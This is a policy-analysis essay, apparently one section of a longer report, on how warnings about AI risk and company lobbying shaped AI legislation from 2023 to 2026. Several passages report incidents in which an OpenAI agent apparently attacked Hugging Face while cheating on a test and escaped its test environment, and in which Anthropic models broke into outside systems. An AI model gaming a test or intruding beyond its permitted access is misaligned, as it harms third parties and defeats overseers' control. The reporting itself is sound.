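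The survey reached 129 legislators in 44 states. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern, with similar shares among Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%). The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred a softer approach. Republicans also thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies.

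People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't. The sample is also small, with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A six-point gap between the parties could easily be chance in a sample of that size, but a 29-point gap very probably isn't.

The history of an Idaho law shows how the definition of a problem can matter. In 2019 the state considered a bill on software that assesses whether a defendant should go free before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers replied that this was "a theoretical potential problem", while the unfairness of the existing bail system was real. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead, and dropped a requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias. The legislature passed the new version unanimously.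 (One of its keenest supporters was the head of a bail industry group, whose members stood to lose business to the software.)

Critics of extinction talk often say that speculative dangers distract from real ones. A lawyer in Idaho made the same argument against people worried about algorithmic bias, which those critics consider a real danger. Whether a danger seems speculative evidently depends on what else the speaker wants lawmakers to do.

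Bills addressing bias also met Republican opposition in other states. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to judge their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a stricter Colorado measure on facial recognition won more Republican support, after six academics testified for it and none against.

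Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a vague or novel worry unites the parties more easily than one that already divides them, though they accept that vagueness can make a law harder to carry out. If they are right, a warning about machines beyond human control has a political advantage over a warning about racist software, regardless of which is better founded. But they studied only four laws, which differed in many ways. They also chose only bills that passed, so they can't say how often bills fail for the reasons they describe.

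### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The usual example of warnings leading governments to act is 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI development on 22 March, and a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI followed on 30 May. President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October. In November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around that time.

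The warnings may well have influenced the summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which officials interested only in ChatGPT's effect on offices and schools would have been unlikely to choose. The extinction statement did reach powerful people, since Ursula von der Leyen repeated it in a speech that September.

But the order of events does not prove that the warnings led to the summit and the institutes. Governments impressed by ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have created both even if nobody had written any letters. ChatGPT may explain both the alarm and the summit, just as it may explain both the alarm and the investment of that year. If so, the warnings may have affected only what the summit discussed.

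The sequence also lets people check whether attention to immediate harms fell as attention to extinction rose. Swoboda and colleagues argued against the distraction hypothesis using a 2023 analysis of laws, internet searches, social media followers and charitable grants. Its evidence included Biden's order, which covered several present harms, and the bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November on issues such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

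In a statistical model of Google searches, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by the same amount. The model found no clear effect for most other topics. The Ford Foundation also increased its funding for the League, from $570,000 over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

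This is decent evidence that interest in immediate harms did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT, and interest in bias might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations also often decide on grants months before they announce them. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk, conceded that Bletchley gave some support to the other side. Only one of the summit's roundtables on risk covered democracy, human rights and fairness, though the organisers had answered that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

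Political attention to AI safety doesn't necessarily last. The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name.

### The attack and the resignation

In 2026 Congress reacted to an incident and an argument within two months of each other. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July and attributed it to an agent trying to cheat on a test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

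Several lawmakers used the attack to support specific proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited it when they introduced a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that can rapidly shut a model down. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said it showed why the renamed institute needed more resources. At the end of July, after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill that she and Obernolte were already working on. On 3 September, two more representatives announced a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

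Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included politicians who do not often comment on AI.

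Some accounts also gave Coxon credit for legislation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that his post had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill. This probably refers to the bill by majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Cruz was already describing it as joint work the day after Coxon resigned.

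The dates rule out some other claims about what caused what.

| Response | When | Could the July attack have caused it? | Could Coxon's resignation have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's bill on catastrophic risks | In preparation well before late July | Probably not, but it may have added urgency | No, but it put the sponsors under pressure |
| Bill by six House members for independent security audits | July | Doubtful; it sets up a whole accreditation scheme | No |
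| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Soon after 21 July | Plausible; the sponsors cited it | No |
| House bill on the security of AI agents | 3 September | Plausible; its sponsors presented it as a response | No |
| California's law on AI auditors | Signed 9 September | Unclear | No; the legislature had already passed it |
| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 9–10 September | Yes; the attack is its subject | It may have affected the timing |
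| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Announced the same week | Possibly | Possibly, though Sanders was already working on AI legislation |
| Calls for a special session of Congress | From 9 September | Only as background | Yes |

Even in the cases marked "plausible" in the table, the sponsors may have had a draft ready and merely found a good moment for it. Lieu more or less admitted to using Coxon's resignation this way. According to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he had introduced his kill-switch bill weeks before the resignation, which he called "exhibit number 739" for why Congress should pass it.

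Hawley's investigation had more than one cause. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that he told OpenAI "new, disturbing evidence" had sparked the investigation and complained that the company had redacted important details. Other lawmakers had been sending OpenAI similar questions for weeks. But Hawley also used that week's warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

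On this evidence, the attack led to more specific proposals, while the resignation made a wider range of politicians feel they had to say something. This makes sense because lawmakers can see from an attack what went wrong and propose a switch, a security standard or a penalty to deal with it. A resignation letter about extinction shows them how frightened the writer is, but not what to put in a bill.

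The comparison is imperfect because Coxon spoke seven weeks after the attack was disclosed. Nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to him if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

### Why people listened to Coxon

Nick Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton, Nate Soares and Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings before Coxon, and people had already resigned from OpenAI over safety.

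Some of the politicians who reacted had already heard similar warnings. Cruz called Coxon's posts "highly concerning" and said on television that they reminded him of a conversation with Elon Musk on Cruz's podcast the previous year. Musk had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20%, which is close to the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Cruz can't have been reacting to a new, higher estimate, so something other than the claim itself must have changed.

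The July attack is probably one reason lawmakers paid attention. Coxon's prediction that AI could escape control seemed less far-fetched because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. Trahan immediately connected the prediction to these incidents, complaining that safety researchers were resigning while powerful models were "breaking out of their labs".

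Coxon was also harder than usual to dismiss as a salesman because he gave up his equity when he left. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that he anticipated the charge of criti-hype in his posts, insisting that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded calmer in public than in private. Colleagues still at Anthropic then agreed with him under their own names. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI, added that more senior people tend to worry more. Two more researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had resigned by that Thursday. Several frightened employees in one week suggest that the fear is common among people who know the systems. Their warnings are therefore more likely to be sincere, though the prediction could still be wrong.

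Publicity must have helped. Coxon's posts had nearly 76 million views within hours and more than 100 million within days. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* lists four kinds of information that earlier research suggests may draw politicians to a problem: public concern, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics. The posts became news and made the public's concern visible almost immediately, and once Democrats began to speak, Republicans had rivals to answer. The posts contained no statistics apart from Hubinger's guess.

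An election was also two months away. Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won control of Congress. Solender quotes one, Joe Morelle, as saying Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing for four years. Politicians who say such things may be sincerely worried, but they would have less reason to say them in a year without a campaign.

All of these causes were present in the same week, so one episode can't show which mattered most. Earlier insiders had also given up good jobs and made much the same claim, which suggests that the attack and the show of agreement among colleagues mattered more. However, AI was far more capable and better known in 2026 than when Hinton left Google.

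The warning put some lawmakers off. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff the trouble of learning about the subject. This lawmaker doubted the extinction warning and favored oversight anyway, but wanted to leave the work to somebody else. People who worry about AI being dismissed as hype would expect roughly that, though one anonymous politician is not much evidence.

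### What the attention produced

Lawmakers who paid attention to AI still disagreed about what to do, and Coxon's advice differed from that of the people who cited him. He told NBC on 13 September that Congress should let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term plan. He thought a kill switch would work on many systems for now but would soon be useless against AI that had spread across the internet. Sanders and Casar wanted to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

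Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" leave present power untouched. The plan to ban superintelligence fits his description best. The bills on kill switches and agent security are different because they concern existing systems and something one of them had just done. But his worry about neglected harms still stands, because none of these bills deals with biased hiring software or copyright theft.

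House leaders showed little urgency. When Coxon resigned, the House had only four more working days before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Three Democrats asked him to cancel the recess until Congress had passed measures on AI, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. Congress had also done little after a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards in 2024, the Associated Press reports in Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

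On 30 September, the Senate held a hearing on the attack. Hawley, who led it, said that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". A lawmaker can accept that principle without believing that AI will kill everyone or that it is especially intelligent.

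Chris Painter, the president of METR, which tests AI models, made the more modest request that companies and the government tell the public more about what AI systems can do, how well the safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Several senators supported him. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House the day before, arguing that a company only "morally bound" by it could stop complying. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

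## What have AI companies and their allies argued when laws were proposed?

Companies can call AI dangerous in a speech without accepting a specific duty. Once lawmakers publish a bill, companies have to support it, oppose it, ask for changes or stay silent, and anyone can compare that choice with the speech. If companies use warnings to shape the rules, we would expect those that warn of danger to ask for rules that suit them, and to get them. We would also expect a bill's opponents to dismiss the danger, and the bill to fail at least partly for that reason, if dismissing the danger spares developers scrutiny.

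### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, with the authority to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in Time, described what Altman's company had requested in Brussels, based on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules.

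The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on "high-risk" AI. Earlier drafts suggested treating general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper opposing this classification. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, while admitting that people could put the model to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also argued that the burden should fall on companies that apply AI to something risky, not on the often larger companies that build the general models.

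OpenAI also wanted officials to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions in education and employment, so that software could draft exam questions or job descriptions without falling under the strict rules. It wanted to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

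The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it no longer included the amendment. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Developers of foundation models got a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training data. Leufer complained that OpenAI asks politicians to regulate it and boasts of its safety measures, but refuses when somebody proposes making those measures the legal minimum.

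OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request. The white paper also predated ChatGPT and came eight months before Altman's testimony, so the company might have changed its mind. But in May 2023, the month of the testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He soon withdrew the threat. Someone can consistently want licences for the most powerful models and light duties for GPT-3, but OpenAI was still asking for regulation in general while resisting the most advanced regulation then proposed.

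It is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels achieved, because Microsoft and Google wanted similar changes and had far more experience lobbying there. In the United States, Congress never created the licensing agency Altman had proposed. He didn't get the burdensome rules that some suspected in 2023 he wanted in order to keep out competitors, and in Europe his company obtained lighter rules for itself.

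### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill would have required safety tests and, because there was no federal law, would have set a national standard in practice. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that they would also have needed a way to turn such a model off.

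Much of the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models and that California's version could drive engineers out of the state, but he did not say that the danger was imaginary. Anthropic first asked for amendments and, after the legislature adopted several, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass the bill.

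Other critics thought the dangers were far-fetched. "It's not science fiction at all," Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. He said people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and asked whether the state would let large AI models make that easier.

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He was therefore not siding with those who thought the danger was invented. He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. The two objections conflict, because a law that also covered small models would burden many more companies, especially the newest and poorest.

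The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Newsom's veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Newsom preferred rules on particular harms and had already approved more than a dozen AI bills of that kind. Mowshowitz thought the real choice was between making companies develop dangerous systems safely and letting them build those systems unsafely, then restricting how people use them. The second option seemed hopeless to him because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users or on the systems themselves.

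Most of the large AI companies fought SB 1047 even though its $100 million threshold spared nearly every start-up, so the fight is poor evidence that large companies welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford. The veto was not the result of a sceptic persuading the governor that AI was overhyped. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety and said the movement behind the bill was "just getting started".

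### The laws that states did pass

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the off switch and the liability for harm and kept mainly duties to disclose information. Anthropic endorsed it that September, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had made commitments under the European code of practice or had an agreement with the federal government. Newsom signed the bill. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after changes that brought it closer to the Californian law.

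The duties became lighter and company support grew. Bills usually become milder as their sponsors look for enough votes, though a critic can call the change regulatory capture. SB 53 also required fairly little change from Anthropic, which had published its own safety policy for years. The law would mostly oblige its rivals to do what it was already doing. That gave Anthropic a selfish reason to support the bill, but the law could still be worth having.

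Companies were less accommodating about laws on the immediate harms of AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination by systems used for decisions such as hiring. xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

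Musk warns that AI could destroy humanity, yet his company sued over a Colorado law on a much more ordinary kind of harm. That fits the distraction argument. But the company sued openly, and nothing suggests that Colorado's lawmakers weakened their act because concern about extinction distracted them.

Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a broad AI bill called SB 5 despite opposition from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. The CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning in its letter of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the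 bill in 2026 but plans to try again.

### The campaign to override the states

Companies that complain about fragmentation usually want "preemption", which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption can increase oversight of companies if Congress replaces the state laws with one strict law, or reduce it if Congress replaces them with nothing.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, offered very little in exchange, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome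 national standard". The proposal would create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

EPIC objected each time that neither the president nor an agency can abolish a state law. It called the March proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

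CCIA's main argument for preemption is cost. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. An economist who thought AI was overhyped would estimate a much smaller saving, so at least this argument against regulation would be less persuasive if people believed the sceptics.

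Wagener's count of state bills also needs careful reading, because companies have to obey only the bills that pass. Legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, about one in nine.

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft of June 2026 offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year block on state laws, and a safety group immediately complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers only developers that train models above SB 53's computing threshold. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

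On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the block into "floor preemption". If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident (the periods here are invented), the original clause would stop a state from newly requiring a report within three days. A floor would allow that requirement but override a state rule that allowed 30 days. This protects states that want stricter rules, but leaves companies with many of the differences between state laws that they complain about.

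Two weeks later the sides met at a conference, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia said "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, replied that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Opponents of licensing make the same point about small businesses when they accuse Anthropic of wanting to crush start-ups. The point can be true in both cases, but Schruers's version is also useful to large companies, since they too would have fewer laws to obey.

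None of these speakers claimed that AI was too weak to need rules. All three panellists, Schruers included, agreed that it needed more oversight.

### Money on both sides

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but not all for the same cause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund favours a single light federal framework and campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

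If leading AI developers wanted only to profit from fear, they would be unlikely to split like this, with Anthropic funding support for safeguards and the president of another developer funding opponents of them. Anthropic's spending is consistent with the narrower charge that it seeks rules that suit it, but also with the company meaning what it says.

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AI was an issue in the campaign despite the industry's spending. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to *Priorities And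 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive asked his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

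His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would permanently give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that they could check the training of models as well as the finished product. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid competitors from making such agreements. Third, the United States would seek an arrangement with China. Amodei said that pacing did not mean stopping, and noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

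Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new abilities back from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Delaying releases would not have prevented the attack that worried Amodei, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a model the public could not yet use. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a collective slowdown, pointing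 out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

#### Sacks and Trump

David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, had distrusted Anthropic for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site, reports that in May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries that people had "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". That October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences.

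Amodei had answered the October accusation by saying that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, so it made no sense for the company to damage them. He also said that Anthropic had long preferred one federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, according to MEXC's Indonesian-language article *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. The first argument is only partly convincing, because a costly licence would hurt start-ups that train rivals to Claude, but not the customers that build apps on it.

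After the September essay, Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" and that politicians had reasons to encourage it before an election. He said that if Amodei believed AI would end humanity, he should explain how he would make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead" (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Sacks wanted developers to slow down if they thought they should, without asking for anything in return, and to answer for their products under liability law (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

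"If you can't control it, then don't do it" is reasonable advice to a manufacturer. But Sacks also said that if America paused, China would "race ahead". Amodei could reply that if one company paused, its competitors would race ahead too, which is why he wants coordination. Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and catastrophic risk is largely about damage greater than that.

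Trump, who called the fear of AI a "hoax", asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The newspaper's columnist replied by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation because it benefits them. Trump's question doesn't prove that the fear is a hoax. If the rules would ruin Anthropic, asking for them suggests that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is frightened, and even if he has an ulterior motive because they would enrich the company, he may still be right.

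#### Would slowing down protect the leader?

The complaint about self-interest came from both left and right. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would burden new companies with costs that only established ones can bear. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine it receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Those ties don't show that METR was lenient with anyone. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and a company has obvious leverage over an evaluator it chooses and pays.

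In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition produces a race to the bottom. He objects to letting the industry oversee that race, especially when Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He grants that Amodei's worry may be sincere.

A slowdown could help or hurt the leading company, depending on the rule. Suppose the leader's model scores 100, a rival's scores 90, and both gain 10 points a month. The rival is one month behind. If a speed limit halves everyone's progress, the gap stays at 10 points, but the rival needs two months to reach the leader's current score. If the rule stops everyone at 120 until safeguards improve, the leader gets there in two months and has to wait, and the rival catches up a month later. In his essay, Amodei asks for limits on the *rate* of progress, which would preserve a lead in this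 simple example. A start-up too small for the rule to cover would gain on both companies.

#### China

Opponents and supporters of a slowdown both cite competition with China. Sacks predicted in August that "China's gonna win" if models had to wait for approval. Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, and his plan combines a slowdown with restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, therefore called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

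The columnist in The New Indian Express makes a sharper criticism, based on a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two players race each other, and agreement becomes harder as the winner's prize grows and easier as each player takes the chance of catastrophe more seriously. By that reasoning, convincing Beijing of the danger does more to secure an agreement than cutting off China's chips. Amodei writes three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with China about incidents. Trump's remark makes agreement harder still, because telling a rival that the winner takes everything gives that rival no reason to stop.

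### The White House accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, Trump signed a two-page agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it commits the companies to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a supervising board committee. Under the agreement, companies should also keep their models from hacking into other people's systems, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done or come close to doing.

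The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Outside auditing resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but the accord contains no limit on the pace of development, which is the second. It also names no government auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass quite different inspections. That may be why companies that disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). According to the accord, though, it "may make sense" to turn the controls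 into law some day.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes beyond self-regulation and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. The outline goes much further than the accord, but an outline is easier to support than a bill, and Anthropic has not yet faced a bill that contains all five parts.

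### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Positions of companies and their allies | What they said about the danger | What they asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google sought changes | OpenAI: real in some uses, but its own safeguards were good | No automatic "high-risk" label for general models | Parliament's June 2023 text largely agreed |
| US licensing agency, May 2023 | Altman proposed it | Real | Licences for the most powerful systems | Congress did not create it |
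| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable; Musk in favour | OpenAI: a matter for the federal government | OpenAI: federal rules; Anthropic: amendments | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI sought changes | Anthropic: real | OpenAI: credit for commitments made elsewhere | Newsom signed it |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024–26 | xAI and the Justice Department sued | – | An end to the law | The state replaced it with a weaker one |
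| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | CCIA opposed | Beside the point; it feared fragmentation | A veto | Lamont signed it |
| Federal override of state laws, 2025–26 | CCIA and the White House in favour | Mostly beside the point; they cited cost and American leadership | One light national standard | Senate rejected a moratorium 99–1; no statute by December 2026 |
| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | Altman and Musk partly in favour; Sacks, Trump and Zuckerberg unconvinced | Amodei: real and close; Sacks: "a panic"; Trump: a "hoax" | Amodei: evaluators and speed limits; Sacks: liability | No law by December 2026 |
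| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies signed | Real enough to need controls | Self-policing with outside auditors | In force, but voluntary |

AI companies have taken different positions on regulation, and sometimes a single company's positions have been inconsistent. OpenAI asked for licensing in Washington, resisted duties in Brussels and Sacramento, and later promised to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic has supported rules more consistently, though it has favoured ones close to what it already does. Trade groups seldom argue about whether AI is dangerous, because they can object to the cost of rules or to fragmented regulation whether or not it is.

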